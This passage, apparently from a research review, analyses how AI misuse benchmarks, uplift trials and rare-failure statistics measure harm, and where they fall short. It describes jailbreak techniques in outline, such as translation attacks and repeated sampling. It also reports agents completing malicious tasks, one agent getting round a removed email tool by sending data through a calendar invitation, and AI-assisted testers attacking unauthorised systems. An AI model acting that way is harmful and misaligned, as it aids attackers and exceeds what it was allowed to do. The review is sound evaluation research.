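where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two grades run from 0 to 1. The result is the mean over all questions. This is a better measure of help than a yes-or-no label, but a useful answer about a petty crime scores the same as a useful answer about a mass killing. The benchmark also leaves out the most dangerous knowledge by design. Souly and colleagues chose questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, so that researchers could grade and publish the answers safely.

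In *AgentHarm*, Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) tested actions instead of answers. Each of their 110 basic tasks asks an AI agent to do something malicious with simulated tools, such as finding a forger online and ordering a fake passport. A checklist gives partial credit for steps such as using the right tools in the right order, writing to the right address and asking for the right document. The main result is the mean score across tasks. Each of the 11 categories has ten basic tasks, so terrorism has the same weight as copyright. The tasks are fairly easy, and Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that completing them doesn't amount to a dangerous capability.

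### Scoring in 2026

Researchers still borrow from these benchmarks, but newer tests are longer and use finer grades. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, uses sequences of 12 prompts that follow a crime from planning to expansion. The crimes are romance scams, identity theft and impersonating a chief executive. A model grades each answer from 1 to 6 on two scales, how ready it is to use and how much it adds to what a web search would find.

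Mai and colleagues report the share of answers at each grade. On readiness, 5.6% of answers got a 4 or higher, meaning a criminal could use the material immediately. For models retrained to remove their safety guardrails, the share was 22.5%. Mai and colleagues chose the three crimes partly for their impact and cite average losses of more than £10,000 for chief-executive fraud, but the size of the loss doesn't affect the grades.

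*K2-Horizon* (2026), a November report on a family of open-source models, grades the severity of 254 runs in which an agent faced a malicious task. It then gives the share of runs below severity 2, the point at which the agent's help becomes actionable. K2-Horizon stayed below that point in 58.3% of runs (148) and a rival model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in 58.7% (149). The score would be the same whether the runs at severity 2 or above were mildly useful to an attacker or extremely dangerous.

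| Test | One item | Grade | Main result | Role of severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | A prompt meant to produce a harmful behavior | Success or failure | Share of successes | None |
| StrongREJECT | A forbidden question | 0 to 1 for usefulness | Mean grade | None |
| AgentHarm | A task with simulated tools | Partial credit from a checklist | Mean grade | None |
| Mai and colleagues | An answer in a 12-prompt sequence | 1 to 6 on two scales | Share of answers at each grade | Only in the choice of crimes |
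| *K2-Horizon* | An agent's run on a malicious task | Severity | Share below severity 2 | A single cutoff |

### What the averages leave out

When a benchmark weights every item equally, a kind of harm counts for more in the average if the benchmark contains more examples of it. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (Sun, Chen et al., 2026) tests agents that operate a real phone, on tasks ranging from buying ingredients for explosives to posting fake reviews. Harassment and abuse make up 38.1% of the original examples, and another 11.6% concern content that inflames social divisions, such as flaunting wealth. The average completion rate across the agents run on real phones was 68.8%. That rate is alarming, but an agent could lower it by refusing to write fake reviews while still buying the ingredients for explosives.

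An average over attack methods also measures what an attacker would get by picking a method at random. Souly and colleagues tried 37 ways of getting around the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The best single method had a mean score of 0.74, and most scored far lower. Choosing the best method separately for each question raised the mean to 0.95. A determined attacker can keep trying methods, so the higher figure is a better guide to what they could get.

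Trying each prompt only once can also miss harmful answers. Andriushchenko and colleagues gave three models five tries at each task. GPT-4o averaged 70.7% across all tries and Mistral Large 2 67.4%, but when only the best try counted, Mistral led by 90.8% to 83.7%. Mistral's average varied a lot between runs, so the first ranking is uncertain. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) later tested an older model on 50 plain requests. It gave no harmful answers at first, but when asked each request 100 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to half of them.

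The choice of grader can matter even more. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. A program that looked for common refusal phrases counted this attack as successful 96.0% of the time, while a model that checked whether the answers were useful counted it as successful 2.7% of the time. Many answers from one of the tested models only translated the request back into English.

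Most benchmarks also treat items as independent, while a real crime needs several steps to work. The 5.6% of ready-to-use answers in the study by Mai and colleagues could mean that models helped with all 12 steps in 5.6% of sequences, or that they helped with only one step in 67% of sequences and with nothing in the rest. The first pattern would produce many more complete plans. Fixed prompts are also unrealistic, because a real criminal would react to each answer. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) describes a system that adapts its follow-up requests to an agent's replies. On scenarios from AgentHarm, the system got agents to complete substantially more of the illegal tasks than single prompts did.

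Some steps cause harm only in combination. Sun and colleagues include actions such as liking posts or reporting accounts, which are harmless once but can be abusive when an agent repeats them thousands of times. A test item that covers one such action can't measure how many times the agent could repeat it.

Few scores account for who is asking. Mai and colleagues varied the attacker, from a person with few technical skills to an organized group, but this had little effect on the models' answers. The choice of model had an effect about 14 times as large on how ready the answers were to use. The attacker's identity could still matter for harm, because a gang with money mules and stolen company emails could make far more from the same answer than a beginner could. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) separates attacks by malicious users from attacks by outsiders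 on an innocent user's agent. On leaks of sensitive information, one model passed 31% of the English tests in the first case and 84% in the second. This distinction is useful, but it puts all malicious users in one group.

Benchmarks tend to exclude requests that look innocent. Mazeika and colleagues removed tasks that many people might want done for good reasons, since developers would be unlikely to block them. This makes sense for a test of refusals, but it excludes the background research on a finance department that could precede a large theft. Andriushchenko and colleagues left out real names and places for ethical reasons, which rules out research on a real target.

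HarmBench contains 100 requests that come with detailed context, such as a profile of a fictional voter and an instruction to write that person a misleading email. These requests are the closest the benchmark comes to testing targeted misuse. Attacks succeeded considerably more often on them than on the standard requests, but this difference isn't visible in a model's overall average.

### A review of 210 benchmarks

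In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 (79%) relied mainly or entirely on the share of items that passed or failed. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels, such as an industry standard. About 68% tested isolated exchanges of one prompt and one answer. The reviewers coded the benchmarks by hand and treat the counts as approximate. The review also covers accidents and bias, so the shares for misuse benchmarks alone may differ.

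Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of each type of request that a model answers by how common that type is in real use. For Claude 3 Haiku, they took refusal rates from a benchmark and frequencies from a collection of real conversations. The model answered 2.2% of self-harm requests and 15.2% of requests for sexual content, a sevenfold difference. Sexual requests were also far more common, so by this formula the model would answer about 800 times as many of them as self-harm requests.

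That last figure corrects the published one. Yu and colleagues report 0.0012 answered requests per query for sexual content, but the correct figure from their inputs is 0.0090. For violence and extremism they report 0.0115, which is higher than the frequency of such requests, and the correct figure is 0.0015. Correcting these errors changes which category comes first, but it doesn't undermine the argument that similar refusal rates can hide very different exposure.

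This method accounts for one more term in the harm equation, the number of attempts, but still leaves out severity. Used alone, it could make the problem with averages worse. Requests for help with a biological weapon are presumably very rare, so weighting by frequency would give them almost no influence.

Yu and colleagues include severity in a second calculation, which estimates what copyright violations could cost a medium-sized AI service in a year. It starts from HarmBench, where GPT-4 Turbo produced copyrighted text in 0.6% of cases. They assume that about 1% of 3.6 million yearly queries try to get around the model's safeguards, that 0.2% of violations lead to legal action, and that a typical award is $31,591:

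$$0.006 \times 0.01 \times 0.002 \times 3{,}600{,}000 \times \$31{,}591 \approx \$14{,}000$$

The calculation shows how a benchmark score can be converted into an estimate of harm, but its typical award is calculated by averaging logarithms, which gives a lower figure than the ordinary average when a few awards are huge. Yu and colleagues put an award two standard deviations above the typical one at $2.9 million. If awards follow a lognormal distribution, the typical award and this larger one imply an ordinary average of about $406,000. Using that average raises the expected cost from $14,000 to about $175,000 for the same benchmark score.

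Severity grades can also be hard to interpret. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* grades an agent's worst action from 0 to 6, depending on whether someone could undo it, whether it affected other people and whether it gave anyone new access. The defense mentioned earlier cut the attack success rate from 48% to 40%, but the number of runs in the top two grades rose from one to three. So few runs reached those grades that the increase could easily be chance. The attacks also came from outsiders who planted instructions in an innocent user's files or messages, so they aren't misuse by the user.

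A second result from the same work is more convincing because it doesn't depend on a small difference in rates. Another defense removed the agent's email tool and reduced the measured attack success rate to zero. But in one run, the agent sent the attacker's message to an outside address through a calendar invitation. The standard check tested only for an email, so it recorded the run as safe.

Even this scale does not measure how much is at stake. Sending an outsider a trivial file would get a grade of 4, and so would sending them $50 million, because both affect someone other than the user. Granting access to a worthless folder would get a 5.

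### Thresholds in deaths and dollars

Developers have separate tests of dangerous capabilities, so they can reply that they don't use these benchmarks to look for catastrophe. Some of their policies define catastrophic harm by its size. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* concerns "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model has "High" capability if it could amplify existing pathways to such harm and "Critical" capability if it could open unprecedented ones.

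Other developers have described the harm in words. Vaccaro and colleagues quote commitments from January 2026 or earlier by Anthropic to identify models that "significantly help" people deploy CBRN weapons, and by Google to track help with "high impact cyber attacks". Neither phrase contains a number, so each company has to decide what counts as "significantly" or "high". Vaccaro and colleagues also found that companies test such commitments with different tasks and criteria, which makes their results hard to compare.

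California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers the most advanced AI models. It defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must also contribute in specific ways. Giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon counts, but a cyberattack or theft counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The $1.5 billion Bybit theft exceeded the damage threshold, but if human thieves had directed an AI model to carry it out, it might not have qualified.

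The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists four kinds of systemic risk, including CBRN weapons and large-scale cyberattacks, but sets no minimum number of deaths or financial loss. Companies that sign the code define their own risk tiers, mainly by what a model can do. OpenAI notes in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models under the EU's AI Act, that its separate Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently, so one company can work with more than one definition.

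These thresholds partly address the criticism of averages, because a developer that looks specifically for help with mass killing won't let good behavior on copyright requests offset bad results there. But a threshold for deaths or dollars covers only the harmful outcome. The think tank CSIS recommends also naming the attacker, the resources the attacker already has and the obstacle that the model would remove.

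### From a threshold to a test score

OpenAI's work on hacking shows how different a test can be from the harm threshold it is used to assess. Under its framework, OpenAI considers whether a model could amplify existing ways of causing thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. To help judge this, it uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into practice systems to find hidden pieces of text. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on such an exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later.

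The jump from 27% to 76% is good evidence that the newer model was better at hacking, but the score doesn't measure financial losses or deaths. Two models could each score 76% and fail different challenges, and those failures might matter a great deal for an attack on a power grid or not at all. Harder challenges don't necessarily represent worse outcomes either. CSIS similarly separates how difficult a harmful outcome is to reach from how bad it would be.

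Developers can still use an average score as an early warning. If a model fails nearly all the simple challenges, it probably can't run a sophisticated attack alone, so a developer can rule out the worst cases with little testing. The average becomes less useful as scores rise, because a model that solves most practice challenges might or might not be able to cause a disaster.

OpenAI takes precautions before a test proves that a model is dangerous. When it published the capture-the-flag scores, it said it was planning as though each new model could reach the High level. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that, based on expert assessments and its own tests, the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. This cautious approach counts doubt against the model, so the exact score matters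 less. Outsiders also can't reconstruct the decision from a percentage, because much of it rests on expert judgment.

### The space below catastrophe

OpenAI's threshold for economic damage, "hundreds of billions of dollars", means at least $200 billion. That is nearly ten times the $20.9 billion in losses that people reported to the FBI in 2025, and about 57 times the $3.5 billion listed for NotPetya in Cyentia Institute's data. No cyberattack described so far comes close to the threshold.

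OpenAI acknowledges this gap. It set the threshold high so that the worst risks get enough attention, and it states that its other safety measures also address less severe harms. This division is reasonable if some other test covers the harms below the threshold. OpenAI also handles persuasion outside the framework, through rules for its models and investigations of misuse. Investment fraud depends heavily on persuasion, so it would probably fall outside the framework too, although it cost victims more than any other crime in the FBI's figures.

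A $50 million theft would devastate most companies, but it is one four-thousandth of $200 billion and one-twentieth of California's $1 billion limit. Twenty such thefts would total $1 billion, but the law counts each incident separately. In an ordinary benchmark, a request related to the theft would be one item among hundreds, with the same weight as a request for a fake review.

Many of the costliest known attacks fall in this middle range. The 103 extreme events that Cyentia Institute examined had a median loss of $47 million, so a $50 million theft would be typical of them. All 103 together cost $18 billion, less than a tenth of the smallest loss that could meet OpenAI's definition, so an evaluator who tested only for catastrophe would miss all of them.

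The chief-executive fraud that Mai and colleagues tested is the right kind of crime for this range, and their 12 prompts cover more of it than a single prompt could. But the same ready-to-use email could cost a small firm £10,000 or a multinational £40 million, depending on who receives it and what that person can approve. To distinguish these cases, the test would have to specify the victim's payment limits and the checks on large transfers, then measure whether the model helps an attacker get past them.

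## Can uplift studies detect rare successes?

Uplift studies, which compare people with and without AI, work well when success is common. For example, a recent study of hacking found a clear effect with only 40 participants. When success is rare, these studies need far more participants than anyone has recruited so far. In the largest laboratory trial, only nine of 153 participants reached the main goal, too few to tell whether AI had doubled the success rate or halved it.

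### The Active Site trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners do practical work in a biology laboratory. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 could use the internet but no AI tools.

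Participants worked alone in up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Active Site, the research nonprofit that ran the trial, gave them goals and a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols, so they had to work out their own methods and materials. The five tasks used low-risk materials and together modeled the work of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Three of the tasks formed the core workflow, and the main measure of success was completing all three. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

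Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core workflow, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A one-sided test of whether AI raised the success rate gave a P value of 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favorable to AI about three times in four. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

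AI did seem to help people get further. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the control group (P = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. Using a model of how far people progressed, they estimated the probability that AI helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. The count of 21 out of 22 is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody can reach a late step without passing the earlier ones, so a group that starts ahead tends to stay ahead.

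After seeing how few people had succeeded, Hong and colleagues chose to pool all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which combines the evidence with mild starting assumptions and gives a probability for each possible size of effect. They estimate that AI multiplies success by 1.42 on a typical task of this kind (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62) and by 1.32 on the full core workflow (0.69 to 2.35). They conclude that the average uplift is probably modest and that effects above 2.6 are unlikely.

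That upper bound is useful, but it depends on the pooling. The model estimates AI's effect on the rare full success partly from the more common successes on single tasks, which assumes that AI's effects on different tasks are related. If AI made little difference to most people but a large one to someone already close to finishing, a model of the average effect could miss that second effect.

Participants do seem to have differed a lot. In the control group, about 18% completed the cloning task and 12% completed the virus-production task, which was open only to people who had already succeeded at growing cells. If success at the two tasks were unrelated, about 2% of the group, or one or two people, would have completed both, but five did. The successes probably came from a few capable or persistent people, who are the ones an evaluator would most want to know about.

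The disappointing result was due partly to the models' mistakes, not only to the participants' lack of hands-on skill. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) analyzed the participants' conversations and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. It also found that models from 2026 give more accurate advice, so a repeat of the trial with current models might have a different result.

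Many participants also made limited use of the models. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image, although sending a photograph is an obvious way to ask whether an experiment looks right. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But people who used AI more were not clearly more likely to succeed at growing cells, so heavier use alone might not have changed the result.

### How many participants would it take?

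Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates. Based on pilot simulations, they expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core workflow, a difference they could have detected with about 75 people per group. Outside forecasters also overestimated success rates. Their median forecast was 12% without AI and 27% with it, according to *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* by Parry, Williams and colleagues.

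The number of people needed depends on the two success rates, p₀ without AI and p₁ with it. A standard approximation for each group is

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)\,]}{(p_1 - p_0)^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the usual 5% significance level. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which means that the study would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. For a rise from 5% to 10%, the formula gives about 432 people per group, and a slightly more exact version gives 435. The table uses the more exact version and shows what it would take to detect a doubling from various starting points:

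| Success rate without AI | Success rate with AI | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | about 80 |
| 5% | 10% | about 435 |
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 23,500 |

Detecting a doubling of the success rate takes about 65 or 70 successes across the two groups, so each time success becomes ten times rarer, the study has to be about ten times as large. Active Site's trial had nine successes, four in the AI group and five in the control group. The AI group would have needed 13 to show a significant benefit on the trial's one-sided test. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

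A larger trial would be expensive but possible. One of the researchers, writing for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, puts the cost of the original trial at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, a trial with 870 people would cost nearly $11 million, though the real figure would be lower because most of the costs are fixed. Detecting a doubling from 0.1% would take about 47,000 people, which no laboratory could accommodate.

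Studies can get around this problem by measuring outcomes that happen more often. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that one or two lucky participants can swing the result for the full workflow, while differences on single tasks and steps are easier to detect. But progress on the steps may not lead to success at the end. In the cloning task, the AI group was ahead at every step except the last, where the control group finished slightly ahead. The gap at the last step could easily be chance, but a study that stopped one step earlier would have made AI look more helpful.

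### Biology on a computer

At about the same time, a study of biology tasks done entirely on a computer found a large benefit from AI. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organization SecureBio, gave 57 novices difficult questions and coding problems from eight benchmarks. After adjustment for differences between participants and tasks, their accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and over 17% with AI.

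Zhang and colleagues describe the AI group as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Odds compare right answers with wrong ones, so they grow faster than accuracy, which rose by a factor of roughly three and a half. That is still a large effect, and the AI group did better on seven of the eight benchmarks. On the eighth, the researchers had given participants the key scientific paper, so AI had less to add.

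With 57 people, the study was much smaller than Active Site's, but it could detect an effect because it collected many answers. Ten people without a science or technology background answered all the written questions, switching between working with and without AI. Another 47 with programming experience mostly did one coding task each, with or without AI. Many answers from ten people give a good estimate of how much AI helped those ten, but are much weaker evidence of how much the benefit varies among novices generally. That variation is what matters if only an unusual person could cause harm.

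Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four benchmarks that allowed a comparison. This may overstate the novices' advantage, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question while the novices had ample time. The best AI model working alone often did better than the novices using AI. Many participants probably made the model's results worse, so a study of novices using AI can understate what the same model could do for someone who used it well.

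The two studies gave participants several of the same models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so the gap between their results mainly reflects the different tasks. Zhang and colleagues' study is evidence that AI helps novices find and apply specialist knowledge, but it doesn't show that they could use that knowledge at a laboratory bench. The Active Site trial is evidence that mid-2025 models did not make the average novice several times more likely to finish the practical work in eight weeks. A doubling is not ruled out, and Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case.

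### Amazon's threshold rule

A developer can't decide whether to release a model from an average gain alone, because somebody must also set a limit on how much gain is acceptable. If the developer sets that limit after seeing the results, it can choose one that the model already meets. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, published in July 2026, sets the limits in advance.

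Amazon's researchers applied the framework to a model before its release. They recruited people with limited scientific training to play the attacker and write plans for hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. The study produced usable results from 527 "red teams", each a single participant. Experts who didn't know which participants had used AI scored each stage of a plan for qualities such as accuracy, completeness and chance of success, and estimated the whole plan's chance of achieving its goal.

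There were three groups. One wrote plans without AI on the first day and revised them with AI on the second. Another wrote plans without AI and then stopped, and the last wrote plans with AI from the start. The main rule counts AI's help as material if at least one rating meets these conditions for both new and revised plans:

- The difference between the groups is statistically significant after a correction for testing many ratings at once.
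- The average rating rises by at least 10% of the scale, such as ten points on a scale from 0 to 100.

The framework's main rule applies a threshold to the difference between two averages, though the framework also includes counts of how many people pass some level of danger, as the word "exceedance" suggests. Suppose that in a group of 45 people, AI raises one person's chance of success from 0% to 90% and does nothing for the rest. The average rises by two percentage points, far below the ten that the rule requires. If AI instead raised everyone's chance from 5% to 16%, the gain would be large enough. The statistical test is also poor at detecting a large gain by one person, because it compares the order of the ratings, and moving one plan from the bottom to the top hardly changes the overall order.

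A secondary criterion comes closer to looking for unusual successes. A domain meets it if at least 10% of the AI-assisted plans contained instruction that experts rated as good as an expert's. All four domains met it, with shares from 19% for biological plans to 69% for chemical ones. But this count covers only plans written or revised with AI, so it measures how good the instruction was, not how much it improved the result. For example, most of the AI-assisted chemical plans contained expert-level instruction, yet there was no material uplift under the main rule.

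Only the radiological domain met the main rule for material uplift. Amazon then retrained the model and updated its content filters, and in follow-up tests the model no longer exceeded the limits. This is a good use of an uplift study because the result led to a specific change and a retest. The finding of no material uplift in the other three domains is less reassuring because the rule could easily miss a real effect.

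One reason is that material uplift requires AI to help with both new and revised plans, while an attacker needs only one kind of help. A group that already has a plan may want only corrections. In the chemical domain, AI came close to the threshold for improving the practical side of existing plans, such as avoiding detection, but this could not count as material uplift without a similar gain for new plans.

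The measure of help with existing plans could instead overstate the model's effect. Participants spent up to six hours on their plans on the first day and another four on the second, when they had AI. Nobody revised a plan without AI, so the study can't separate the model's contribution from the benefit of four more hours and a fresh look. A fourth group that revised without AI would have made it possible to separate the two.

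Another criterion compares the plans' average chance of success with the record of real plots in the same domain, so a rating that passes in one domain can fail in another. Experts gave the radiological plans a 23% chance of delivering the weapon, which passed the 7% threshold. They gave the chemical plans 11%, which fell short of the 55% threshold. The thresholds are based on how often past plotters managed to use a weapon, which for radiological weapons was three cases out of 42.

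All the ratings are also judgments about written plans. Amazon's researchers could not safely test whether a plan would work, and they acknowledge that all research of this kind has this limit.

### Breaking into a test network

Hacking is easier to study, because researchers can build a network and let people attack it. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) matched 40 people into 20 pairs, mainly by their experience in penetration testing, where an organization hires people to break into its systems and report the weaknesses they find. The study then chose at random which member of each pair could use AI. Each person had eight hours to attack a copy of the same network. Those with AI used Claude Code, a coding agent, running the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

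Experts graded each weakness by severity, from one point for a weakness that revealed minor information to eight for one that gave complete control of a system. A participant's score was the sum of these points. The researchers also recorded which participants got beyond the public-facing part of the network and found a weakness on an internal system.

| Result | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
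| Mean score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 2.5 |
| Median score | 13 | 56.5 | 4.3 |
| Reached internal systems | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 4.3 |
| Highest score | 158 | 135 | 0.85 |

The size of the uplift in this experiment depends on which of these figures an evaluator reports. AI helped most participants a great deal, and the person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, but the highest score came from someone without AI. That doesn't show that AI is no help to the best attackers, because each group's highest score comes from one person, and nobody knows how those two people would have scored in the other group.

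The number who reached internal systems is more reliable. If AI made no difference, the probability of a gap as large as 13 against 3 would be about three in a thousand, according to a simple test that ignores the pairing. Forty people were enough here because success was fairly common and the effect was large. If AI had raised the success rate from 1% to 4%, a study of the same 40 people would almost certainly not have detected the effect, although the ratio would have been about the same.

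Yu, Zhang and colleagues also let the AI agent attack the network by itself. It scored 76 points, more than the average participant with AI, but it earned them all in the public-facing part of the network and never found a weakness on an internal system. For a company whose valuable data sit on internal systems, the total score would be the wrong measure, even though it gives more weight to severe weaknesses.

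AI also led people to attack systems they had no permission to test. Fifteen of the 20 participants with AI did so at least once, compared with two of the 20 without it. Four people made 87% of the AI group's 505 attempts, so even in this small study the average participant was unlike the few who made most of the attempts. A criminal wouldn't care about permission, but the same tendency could spread damage to organizations the criminal never meant to attack.

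### Novices or experts?

Most biology trials recruit novices, and critics argue that this is the wrong group. Skilled people can ask better questions and notice wrong answers, so they should benefit from a new model before novices do. By the time a trial shows that novices can complete the work, people with some training may have had dangerous help for years. Critics also point to past attackers with scientific training. Members of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had graduate degrees in science. US investigators concluded that a biodefense researcher had mailed the anthrax letters of 2001.

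Some evidence supports the view that skill matters. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports that skilled participants gave AI more detailed and effective instructions, while novices' poor instructions led to errors and failed tasks. In the Active Site trial, earlier experience made no clear difference to how much AI helped, but that analysis covered one task and everyone in the trial was a novice.

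Defenders of novice trials reply that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose one American in a million would attempt a mass killing if they could. That makes 300 would-be attackers among 300 million people, but only 0.2 among 200,000 people with doctorates in biology. The one-in-a-million rate is invented, but the ratio is 1,500 to 1 at any rate, as long as the rate is the same in both groups.

By the harm equation, if severity is equal and each would-be attacker makes one attempt, raising every expert's chance of success by ten percentage points adds as much expected harm as raising every novice's chance by 0.007 points, or one in 15,000. Small increases among novices therefore matter, but novice trials are unlikely to detect them. Detecting a rise from zero to one in 15,000 would take more than 100,000 people in each group, so a trial of 153 people could find no effect even if most of the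 risk added by AI came from novices.

A trial with experts could be much smaller if they succeed more often to begin with. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 10% to 20% takes about 200 people per group. There is also more reason to study experts if their attacks would be more severe, or if people with training are more likely than others to try, but nobody has good figures for either.

Amazon's researchers give two reasons for excluding skilled people. The first is that experts can already plan attacks, so including them would inflate the measured effect. This is unconvincing, because a control group of equally skilled people without AI would account for what they can already do. The second is that most developers' policies focus on whether a model gives new abilities to people who otherwise couldn't pose a threat. This describes the policies fairly, but it doesn't show that they cover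 the people most likely to cause harm.

Uplift studies can also recruit people with partial training, who fall between complete beginners and specialists. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that experts in neighboring fields may use AI to bridge gaps in their knowledge, while specialists are more likely to gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. People with partial training are more numerous than specialists and more likely to succeed than beginners. They are also easier to study. If 20% of them succeed without AI, a study could detect a doubling of that rate with about 80 people in each group.

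Skilled participants differ from one another more than beginners do, so random groups of them are harder to balance. A crossover trial reduces this problem by comparing each person's performance on one task with AI to their performance on a similar task without it. Half would start with AI and half without, in case practice on the first task helped with the second. The tasks would have to be equally hard, and people who started with AI could still apply what they learned from it to the second task. The researcher writing for METR expects trials with teams of experts to be substantially harder to run than novice trials, partly because success at new research is difficult to define, but considers them essential for studying misuse that is unlikely and very harmful.

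## How can a rare failure be estimated from a limited test?

An evaluator can make a failure more common during a test and then adjust the estimate to compensate, or extrapolate from the prompts that come closest to causing a failure. Both approaches can estimate failure rates too low for ordinary testing to detect, but researchers have checked them mostly on small models or over a modest range. Rare failures are still easier to study in models than in human trials, because a model can answer the same request thousands of times.

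### What a clean run rules out

Suppose a model fails with probability p on each of n independent trials. The chance that it never fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. If we set that chance to 5% and solve for p, we get

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, that of 1 − p is about −p. This "rule of three" gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, since any higher rate would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. After 300 trials without a failure the bound is 1%, so the model could still fail 10,000 times in every million.

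Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied this reasoning to safety benchmarks. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. The table shows how often a model would pass all of them by luck:

| True rate of harmful answers | Chance that all 520 prompts pass | Prompts needed to cut that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | about 300 |
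| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | about 300,000 |

Kaur argues that clean results are still useful when the harm is common. A run of 520 prompts with no failures is about 14 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.5% as at 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. The same result is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. The largest of the eight test suites in Kaur's audit has 2,100 items, but they are multiple-choice questions, not harmful requests. The audit assumes the harm rates because developers have published few estimates of them.

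The rule of three assumes independent trials, but benchmark prompts are often variations on a few templates, so a model that refuses one will probably refuse others from the same template. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts are equivalent to about 153 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.6% to roughly 2%.

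Repeated answers to one prompt cause the same problem. Anthropic tested its Claude 2 model on 328 prompts and reported that four (1.2%) drew a harmful response. But it collected five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many were harmful. The share of harmful responses matters because responses are what users receive, and it could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 1.2%.

A test by a skilled attacker can provide more evidence than a long list of prompts. In a hypothetical example from Kaur, a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is acceptable increase ninefold. A fixed benchmark would need roughly 4,400 prompts without a harmful response to provide as much evidence about a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. However, an expert who sends a hundred prompts and adapts each one to the last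 reply has run only one trial. The evaluator also has to know the campaign's success rates, which requires trying it on a model known to be dangerous. Kaur found that developers almost never report such a rate.

### The same question 10,000 times

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, researchers asked five small open models each of StrongREJECT's 313 questions 10,000 times without a jailbreak. They then counted the questions that got at least one harmful answer.

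| Model | Harmful on one try | Harmful at least once in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
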